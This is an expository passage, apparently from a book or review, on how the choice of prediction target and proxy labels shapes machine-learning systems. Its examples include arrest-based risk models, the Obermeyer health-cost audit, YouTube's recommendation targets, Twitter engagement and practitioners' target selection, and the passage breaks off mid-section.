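The model has five quantities, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Z is how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood. B₀ and B₁ are the person's past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are their past and future arrests. Four coefficients connect them:

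- β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour.
- α is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests.
- γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests.
- δ is how far the part of behaviour that neighbourhood does not explain persists over time.

Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, so β is 0, and the other three coefficients are 0.4. The formulas in the supplement by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a covariance of 0.224 between past and future arrests, 0.16 between past arrests and future behaviour, 0.4 between neighbourhood and arrests, and 0 between neighbourhood and behaviour. These covariances imply that the best prediction of future arrests under squared error is 0.224 × A₀ if the analyst uses only past arrests, and 0.076 × A₀ + 0.370 × Z if the analyst adds neighbourhood.

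Because every quantity has a variance of 1, the mean squared error of a prediction is 1 plus the prediction's variance minus twice its covariance with the outcome. Measured against future behaviour, the prediction from past arrests has an error of 1 + 0.0502 − 0.0717, or about 0.98, and the prediction that adds neighbourhood has an error of 1 + 0.1649 − 0.0244, or about 1.14.

| Inputs used to predict future arrests | Error on arrests | Error on behaviour |
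|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |

Adding neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting arrests, but worse at predicting crime than a model that gives everyone the same score. An analyst who tested it on held-out arrest records would see only the improvement.

Two people each have an arrest record one standard deviation above average. The first lives in a heavily policed area (Z = 1) and the second in a lightly policed one (Z = −1). The model that includes neighbourhood gives them scores of 0.45 and −0.29, but their expected future behaviour is 0.11 and 0.27, which puts them in the opposite order. It takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record where there are more police, so the first person has probably offended less.

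The harm comes from combining neighbourhood as a feature with arrests as the target. If the analyst could train on behaviour instead, adding neighbourhood to past arrests would reduce the error slightly, from 0.974 to 0.970, because the model would learn to discount arrests in heavily policed areas. The harm can also occur when neighbourhood has some link to behaviour. With the other coefficients still at 0.4, the model without neighbourhood predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38, nearly the strength of neighbourhood's direct effect on arrests.

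The theorem behind this example applies to any construct and any proxy with finite variance. Take the best prediction of the proxy from some original features, under squared error, and then the best prediction after adding new ones. The theorem gives the resulting change in error on the construct:

change in error on the construct = reduction in error on the proxy − 2 × C

Here C is the average covariance between the fuller prediction and the construct among cases with the same original features. If C were zero, the error on the construct would rise by exactly as much as the error on the proxy fell. The new features reduce the error on the construct only if C is more than half the reduction in the error on the proxy. In the arrest example, the error on the proxy falls by 0.115 and 2 × C is −0.047, so the error on behaviour rises by 0.162. A larger dataset would not remove the problem, because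 the theorem concerns the best possible predictions.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler test for a single new feature that enters the prediction linearly. Under this test, an analyst leaves the feature out if, among otherwise similar cases, it goes up with the proxy and down with the construct, or the reverse. The analyst can check the relation to the proxy in the records, but usually has to get the relation to the construct from theory or from a smaller group of people for whom the construct was measured directly.

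More features help if the proxy differs from the construct only by independent random noise. Suppose clerks make random errors when they record patients' need, and the errors are unrelated to the patients' other details. The best prediction of the recorded value is then the best prediction of the true value plus the average clerical error, so a feature that improves one prediction cannot worsen the other. Police patrols do not add this kind of noise, because they depend on where a person lives.

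### Two tests on larger datasets

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data did not record later crimes, so the researchers simulated them with a formula. In it, a number, ρ, sets how location relates to crime among people with the same age and number of past arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43 per cent chance of a new offence outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, the chance is 21 per cent if ρ is −1 and 67 per cent if ρ is 1.

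The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a person who went on to offend above one who did not. The model without location did better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was positive enough. An analyst cannot tell from the arrest data which value of ρ is correct, so the study shows which assumption the choice of features depends on, but not which features to choose.

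The second test was the comparison described earlier between medical-cost models with 150 and 128 predictors. Its records were modelled on those in a well-known audit of a health-cost algorithm and included a count of later chronic diseases, so the researchers did not have to simulate illness. The smaller model identified more of the sickest patients, and it also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, so past spending and demographic details help to predict spending by identifying people who use more care. This is stronger evidence than the felony study, though a count of diagnosed diseases is still a proxy for illness, since patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

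Using race in a model is sometimes justified. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a college that predicts applicants' grades from teachers' letters. If teachers write weaker letters for students of one race, a model that knows applicants' race can learn that these students earn better grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. The model can do this because the fault is in an input, the letters, and the target, grades, reveals it. The hospital's model has a faulty target instead. Mhasawade and colleagues show that with such a target, giving a model group membership, or fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness. The model learns each group's spending more exactly, so one cutoff on predicted spending admits the groups at different levels of illness.

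### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Even after the hospital has settled the target, population, inputs, period and loss, several models may tie for the lowest error. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 cases described by two yes-or-no facts, with 25 cases for each combination of the facts. The correct answer is yes when exactly one fact holds and no otherwise. A linear rule, which gives points for each fact and compares the total with a cutoff, can get at most 75 cases right. Four different rules reach 75, each getting a different group of 25 wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and every case gets a yes from at least one rule and a no from another.

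Marx and colleagues then looked for such ties in real data. One dataset held records of 5,380 people whom COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts, had scored. The best linear model mispredicted rearrest for 32.7 per cent of them. The researchers then searched for every linear model whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. For 44 per cent of the people, at least one of these models reversed the best model's prediction, and switching to just one of them could reverse 17 per cent of all predictions. Across eight datasets on reoffending and pretrial release, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

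Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no case only if one of them is wrong, so models can disagree on more cases when prediction is difficult. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that conflicts become less common when a larger model improves accuracy, and also when several models vote and give no prediction if they disagree.

Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They collected 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error between groups. Two rules picked at random agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time, although they often gave very different weights to the same facts. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a person's score, may have helped.

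The two results are closer than 91 and 44 per cent make them look. Marx and colleagues counted everyone whose prediction any rival model could reverse. By a similar count, about 30 per cent of the people in the Catalonia data received conflicting predictions. The true share may be higher, because Singh and Castillo sampled rules instead of searching them all. When Marx and colleagues used a quicker method that sampled models, they found conflicts for only 10 per cent of people in the COMPAS data, down from 44.

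Accuracy cannot break such ties. The starting point of a random search may break them without anyone noticing, or people can add another criterion. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. They argue that an overestimate harms the prisoner. In the test, this policy flagged 27.8 per cent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0 per cent for their ordinary scoring models, but it missed 31.1 per cent of reoffenders, compared with 17.0 per cent. In the hospital's programme, where a low score means no extra care, the same reasoning would favour giving each patient the highest score.

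The choice between equally accurate models matters less if people do not follow the scores closely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate but placed 73.2 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

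When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no applicant was admitted or rejected automatically because of a score. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, and given the margin of error, the effect could be as large as about 1.1 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on admissions, but not one that would matter to an applicant near the borderline.

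### The case for writing the objective down

Human decision-makers also have targets and weigh errors against each other, usually without saying so. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that these choices are easier to examine in an algorithm. Someone who suspects a manager of discrimination in hiring can ask what the manager was looking for, but the manager may lie or not know. Even for a supermarket cashier, good performance could mean a till that balances, punctuality, high sales or customers who come back. If the firm trained a model instead, an investigator could find out which of these it was trained to predict, and on which records. The investigator could also change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, which is impossible with a manager's past decision.

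Their main example is a police force that wants to hire good officers. Some of its past officers made many arrests, while others were good at building trust with local people. If the force trains a model to predict arrests, the model will rank applicants who are likely to make many arrests highest, and over time the department will fill with such officers. The choice of target makes this preference explicit, whereas a recruiter who shared it might just describe every successful applicant as a good fit.

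Kleinberg and colleagues write that "the Achilles' heel of all algorithms is the humans who build them", and they see the danger in how people choose the outcome, the candidate inputs and the training examples. Their argument also depends on rules that require firms to keep the training data and design details and make them available to investigators. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

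The screener is the program that scores applicants, and the trainer is the program that produces the screener. People make important choices in setting up the trainer, but which of the available inputs end up in the screener depends on the data. If left-handed officers perform as well as right-handed ones, the trainer will leave handedness out of the screener, whatever its programmers believe.

Kleinberg and colleagues go further and describe the screener as, in some sense, the inevitable result of statistical principles once people have chosen the outcome, inputs and training data. Marx and colleagues' results count against this. In the COMPAS data, even with those three choices, the loss and the type of model all fixed, a model that performed nearly as well could reverse one prediction in six. Complete records would let an investigator reproduce the screener that a firm used and look for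 others that performed nearly as well. The investigator might find only that the firm kept the first good model its software found.

The defence is strongest when the comparison is with unrecorded human judgement. It is weaker as a defence of the recorded choice itself. A file that lists arrests as the target does not show which alternatives the police force considered, or whether it picked arrests because they were easy to predict. To judge whether arrests were a reasonable target, the investigator needs a view of what police officers are for, which has to come from outside the file.

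## Deployed systems whose results turned on the choice of target

Companies seldom tell outsiders which outcome a commercial model predicts, let alone share the records needed to check it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to both for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They worked with a large academic hospital to obtain the inputs and scores of a program it used to pick patients for extra care, along with the patients' later costs and medical records.

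### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one used a year of insurance claims, which list such things as a patient's age, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the extra care. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

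The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. With R for the score and Y for some later outcome, they checked whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another.

| Outcome, at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
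|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At any given score, Black and white patients had nearly the same costs, but Black patients were sicker. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

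The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each condition added $1,800 to a patient's yearly cost, a Black patient would need one more condition than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, which is about the gap in the table. A more accurate prediction of cost would preserve this gap.

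All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or to get away from work and children. They also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the preventive care they were offered when their doctor was Black.

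The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that raised Black patients' share of the group above the cutoff for automatic enrolment from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers compared the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill.

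This simulation measures the size of the health gap at the cutoff. It does not predict what a retrained program would do, because the swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, information no program has in advance, and never brought in a sick White patient from below the cutoff.

A second experiment comes closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label, using two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

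| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three predicted every outcome reasonably well. The choice of label had a much larger effect on the share of Black patients in the top group, which nearly doubled between the first model and the last. An analyst who looked only at predictive performance could miss this effect.

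The hospital's doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the doctors had enrolled patients at random at each score, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues regard cost as a reasonable choice on its face. The care programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Other tools of this kind therefore probably had a similar fault, though the audit examined only one. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than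 the White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The manufacturer's test showed that a better label was feasible. The researchers hoped to include an improved version in a future release, but a successful test on past records is not evidence that hospitals later received one. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

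The substitute labels are also proxies. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illness, and if that is more common among Black patients, the audit understated the gap. The count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Blood tests avoid some of these problems, but only for patients who were tested. None of the labels measures how much a patient would gain from a nurse's calls. The case against cost therefore rests on comparing it with several other measures of health, which have different faults but all differed from it in the same direction.

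### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube changed the target of its recommendations while the service was running, so some effects of the change are on record. In 2011 its engineers began using machine learning to recommend videos in a way that maximised clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, viewing numbers rose sharply, but the team noticed that users were hopping quickly from one video to the next.

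YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* announced a new target, the time a viewer would spend on the site, counting both the next video and the ones after it. The company soon extended the change to its search results. YouTube later said that views, its old measure of success, fell by 20 per cent as soon as it began using watch time in its recommendations.

The announcement gave two reasons for preferring watch time: people who watch more are probably happier with what they find, and more watching brings in more revenue for the people who make the videos. But more watching can bring in revenue without making viewers happier. The YouTube employee who wrote the later account admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

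Video makers also adapted to the new target. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire. Once people are rewarded according to a measure, they change their behaviour in ways that make it a worse measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

YouTube's engineers knew that watch time was a stand-in for satisfaction. They wrote in a 2016 paper, quoted in the blog post *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), that they rarely observe whether users are satisfied and have to model noisy signals instead. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give four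 or five. Since few people answer, another model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check these predictions.

YouTube also considers more than viewers' satisfaction. It gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It pays people to rate such material according to written guidelines, trains a model to imitate their ratings and shows the lowest-rated videos to fewer people. According to its current help page, the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Even so, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own.

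The evidence comes mostly from YouTube and its employees, who had reasons to present each change as an improvement. It is still good evidence that people choose the target in practice. The system learned from billions of signals which videos suited which viewers, but people at the company decided whether it should aim for clicks, watch time or star ratings.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

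*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is an outside audit that compared the target of Twitter's algorithm with users' own opinions. At the time, the algorithm of Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post or linger on it for two minutes.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

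The study reports differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings in the chronological list varied. Compared with that list, the algorithm's tweets scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for anger and 0.24 higher for hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but its political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what readers wanted to see on most subjects, but a poor one on politics.

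Data on time spent did not reveal this, since Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. The chronological list was a useful comparison because it reflects users' deliberate choices about whom to follow, although the algorithm had influenced some of those choices by showing them accounts.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a different target. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then picked the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because tweets from the other political side had been removed. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

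Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, at least for anyone who hopes that social media will expose people to opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This tie-break added a goal that did not come from the users' answers. The experiment used only twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a real feed built on stated preferences could behave differently. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

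### Records of harm to children

Child-protection agencies decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Hospitals can compare their scores with blood tests, but most of an agency's records describe what officials did. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

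Removal is an imperfect proxy for serious harm, because some harm goes unnoticed and a court may remove a child whom better housing or a helpful relative could have protected. Other available labels have similar problems, since a second report requires someone such as a neighbour or teacher to make it, and a confirmed finding requires an investigator to be convinced. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of an agency in Wisconsin, reports that a case officially opens there only after maltreatment has been substantiated. Any files the agency used to train a model of later outcomes would therefore begin with an official judgement that maltreatment had occurred.

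The inputs also depend on a family's contact with public agencies. The Allegheny model learns from records of public services such as therapy, and these records leave out families who pay for the same help privately. Two children may face the same danger, but a model can give a high score only to the one whose parents appear in the county's files.

Someone who takes a call about a child has to judge first whether the child is safe tonight, which is not what such scores predict. A baby born into a family with a long official history could have a high two-year score when nothing is wrong at home, and a child in immediate danger could have a low one because the family has never met a social worker.

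Developers had done little to find out what these workers needed. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), a survey of algorithms used in US child welfare, found only one study that had consulted them about their concerns. Managers wanted algorithms to make decisions more uniform, and workers felt pressured to use them for that purpose. The workers stressed that they had to be able to explain a score to colleagues and policymakers. The review notes that their ability to do so depends partly on how the developers defined and measured the outcome.

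### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that such cases are more than isolated mistakes that better labels would correct. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition covers a model that predicts students' first-year grades to decide whom to admit. It excludes a model that imitates past admissions decisions, because that model predicts no future outcome, and a model that predicts crime by area, because its predictions are not about individuals.

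To find examples, they went through 387 sources, including the top 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine learning conference, and data-science competitions with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 likely applications and chose eight to study closely. They looked for decisions that mattered greatly in people's lives and for widely used systems, and required that each system still be in use and have enough public documentation. The eight include tools for lending, hiring and child welfare.

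Wang and colleagues list seven recurring shortcomings, one of which is the mismatch between target and construct. Another is that an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring will not keep her enrolled. A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome, as when a high bail amount makes someone more likely to reoffend.

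This criticism is aimed at an influential 2015 argument by Kleinberg, Obermeyer and two co-authors that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs only to know whether it will rain, because carrying it does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real application where a prediction alone was enough to choose the best action.

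Models are also used on people who differ from those in their training data. Wang and colleagues describe a pretrial release tool that developers built from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so its fixed thresholds cause too many people to be detained.

Social outcomes are hard to predict in any case. A model given two facts about a defendant predicted almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial court tool with access to 137. Medical predictions can disappoint too. Epic, a large health-software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 76 to 83 per cent of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

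The remaining shortcomings concern fairness and the people affected. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups will generally produce different false alarm rates. A proper appeals process uses up much of the time and money that automation was meant to save. People also change their behaviour to get a better score, as YouTube's video makers did.

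Wang and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with an imaginary US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, and families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why. Even if the model predicts speeding well, most people would object to using it to decide who may drive.

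The objection applies even to accurate models. Officials who write a rule by hand have to weigh several aims and can defend each condition in it, whereas those who adopt the most accurate model get a rule that nobody designed and can defend it mainly by its accuracy. Accuracy measures how well the model predicts the target, so it cannot show that the target was worth pursuing, that the resulting action will help, or that it is fair to judge someone by where they live. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate. They think developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, whereas critics now have to prove that it does harm.

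They report at least partial evidence for all seven shortcomings in all eight cases. This support is weaker than it may sound, because they drew the list from past controversies and picked cases with high stakes and a public record. Newspapers are also more likely to write about an algorithm after something has gone wrong. Nobody can tell from such cases what share of all predictive systems have a badly chosen target, or how often the harm is large. The argument that these problems arise from the steps of building a model does not depend on a representative sample, but their seriousness must be measured in each system.

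Audits may also miss a bad target when there is no second measure to check it against, as with crimes that nobody reports. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem with using cost as the target because they had another measure of health. The best-known failures may therefore come from fields with fairly good records.

### Comparing a model with the process it replaces

A system could have all seven shortcomings and still make better decisions than the people it replaced. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. If a tired official would decide worse than a flawed score, rejecting the score may harm the people the critics want to protect.

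*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook that shares two authors with *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that this comparison often uses the wrong alternative. Employers and lenders rarely leave important decisions to one person's instinct. They have rules, several people with defined roles, and ways to correct mistakes, which institutions developed because individuals are unreliable. A model that beats an individual's guess may therefore still be a poor replacement for the whole procedure.

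The chapter gives an example of what can be lost, from a system that allocated home care by fixed rules, not machine learning. An assessor had to record whether a patient had any foot problems, and entered "no" because the patient was an amputee. A person deciding how much care to provide would have understood what the question was for.

The health audit cannot show whether the program chose patients better than doctors would have without it, because the doctors in the audit had already seen information prompted by the program. Even if cost was a biased target, a program that predicted it could have found more sick patients, both Black and White, than doctors working from memory. Finding out would require some doctors to work without the scores.

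*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection. When workers had access to an algorithm's predictions, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The study also reports that access prevented two thirds of the most extreme cases of harm, those in the top percentile of an index, but this estimate is likely to be imprecise because a percentile contains few children.

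This is strong evidence that an imperfect model can help. The workers used a score alongside their own knowledge, though, so it does not support letting the model decide alone. The study lists the choice between predicting outcomes and predicting the effect of help as a question for further research.

The result also depended on how the researchers measured success. Hospitals record injuries for their own purposes, so a change in the agency's paperwork is unlikely to explain a fall in admissions. If the researchers had counted removals from home instead, a tool that persuaded workers to remove more high-scoring children would have seemed to predict well, whether or not those children were any safer.

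## How practitioners settle on targets and features

An audit examines a finished system, so it seldom reveals which other targets the builders considered or why they dropped them. To find out, researchers have to watch teams at work or interview them.

People who built models for businesses were writing about these choices long before anyone did fieldwork on them. In 1989 some of these practitioners started a series of workshops on "knowledge discovery in databases", or KDD. Passi and Barocas recount that the group used "data mining" to mean running the learning algorithms, and KDD to mean the whole process of reworking a question, preparing data and interpreting the results. Usama Fayyad and two co-authors wrote in 1996 that much of the effort can go into asking the right question rather than improving the algorithm.

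CRISP-DM, a guide published in 2000, became the most widely adopted description of the data mining process. In its first phase, "business understanding", a team learns what the business wants and turns this into a data mining problem. The guide says very little about how to do this, and practitioners often called it an art. The guide's diagram is circular because teams should return to earlier phases, but guides of this kind still tend to treat formulating the problem mainly as a conversation at the start of a project.

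Some US universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university that charges $20,000 a year could split one full scholarship for a poor student into four $5,000 discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each would pay the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university would take in an extra $240,000 over four years. One critic blames the university's original goal for such schemes, while another thinks data mining itself steers universities towards them. Passi and Barocas object that both critics overlook the work between setting the goal and mining the data, when people decide what counts as a good student and how to weigh quality against cost and diversity.

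### From good leads to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas studied this work at a large US e-commerce and media company, where one of them was a data scientist between June and November 2017. Their fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects details online from people with poor credit or a short credit history who want to finance a car, and sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

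CarCorp's staff disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. But the business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so it defined quality as financeability, the chance that the person could get finance through that dealer. Dealers had different approval processes, so a lead could be good for one and useless for another. The task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it, using dealers' past decisions as the target.

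CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and advised the company to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They settled on credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. CarCorp could not get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that does not lend. But other firms had supplied a rough score range, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of the leads. Adding this range as a feature improved the predictions of financeability. The business team wondered whether a model could predict the range for the other nine tenths, so the range became the target.

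The firms divided the scale differently. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500, so the ranges overlapped and could not serve directly as labels. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts found a simpler approach. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the model would only have to separate leads above 500 from those below.

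Many leads were in the 476 to 525 range and could be on either side of the line. The data scientist's best attempts to separate them were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. He added free tax data on incomes and housing by postal area, but it did not help. Data from the credit bureau Experian might have helped, but he could not tell without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

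The data scientist blamed the data. One of the business analysts thought that his side had expected "magic" and that the problem was inherently hard. People with good credit tend to pay their bills on time and have steady incomes, he said, but people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that the data do not capture, such as divorce or gambling. The team had originally wanted to find leads that dealers would value, but he was now explaining why it could not tell which leads scored above 500.

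Each substitution made sense given the one before, but small gaps can add up over a chain of proxies. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between lead quality and financeability, between financeability and dealers' decisions, and between dealers' decisions and credit scores. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between credit scores and lead quality is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

The new target would also have changed which people dealers heard about. If someone with a score of 480 resembled people that one dealer had often financed, the matching model would send her details to that dealer, while the threshold model would send them to nobody. But someone with a score of 520 whom dealers had turned away out of prejudice might do better under the threshold, because the matching model would learn from those refusals. Passi and Barocas conclude that it is far from obvious which target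 is fairer. CarCorp's staff did not explicitly debate the question. Business requirements, available data and cost influenced the target much more than anyone's moral views.

Several groups shaped the choice of target. The analysts supplied the threshold of 500, the data scientists ruled out targets they could not predict, and dealers limited the options by not sharing their decisions. Such teams have become common enough that Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020), in *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, surveyed 183 people in various data science roles about how they work together. Passi and Barocas picked the CarCorp project because it showed the work of formulation especially clearly, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. A project with fewer difficulties may keep its first target.

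### Making do with the data at hand

To see how target choices work in other organisations, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. They compare what they heard to bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is available. A researcher who designs a maths test decides what to measure before collecting any answers. A data scientist usually inherits records that somebody collected for another purpose, and tries out targets until one is good enough on five criteria:

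- Validity is how well the target captures the construct.
- Predictability is how accurately a model can predict the target.
- Simplicity is how easy the target and the model are to explain and maintain.
- Portability is how easily the same definition can move to another place or institution.
- Resources are what an organisation must spend to put the definition into use and keep it going.

The interviewees often accepted lower validity to satisfy another criterion. The director of a data science team at an education company considered having an essay-scoring program predict several outcomes, which would have been more valid, but chose a single score because the more complex code was unreliable. A data scientist who worked on animal health used coarse information about pets so the model could run in different clinics. Another, developing a maths tutoring platform, decided against giving students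 extra tests because these would take up lesson time.

Standards for predictability were more rigid. One interviewee would continue a project only if the model ranked a case with the outcome above a case without it at least 70 per cent of the time. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people enforce such cutoffs because predictability is easy to reduce to one number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

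Data scientists often replaced a target that fell short, as the CarCorp team did. One who was predicting complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict and switched to kidney disease, which was strongly related to the blood markers in the data. But those markers were also closely related to the definition of kidney disease. If doctors diagnose a condition from a blood test and the model's inputs include a similar test, the model may partly be predicting a measurement from itself. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more if doctors were going to use the model.

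Another strategy was to combine several outcomes. One data scientist wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic" and reasoned that test scores show what a student knows, while grades also reflect effort. The measure was therefore the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

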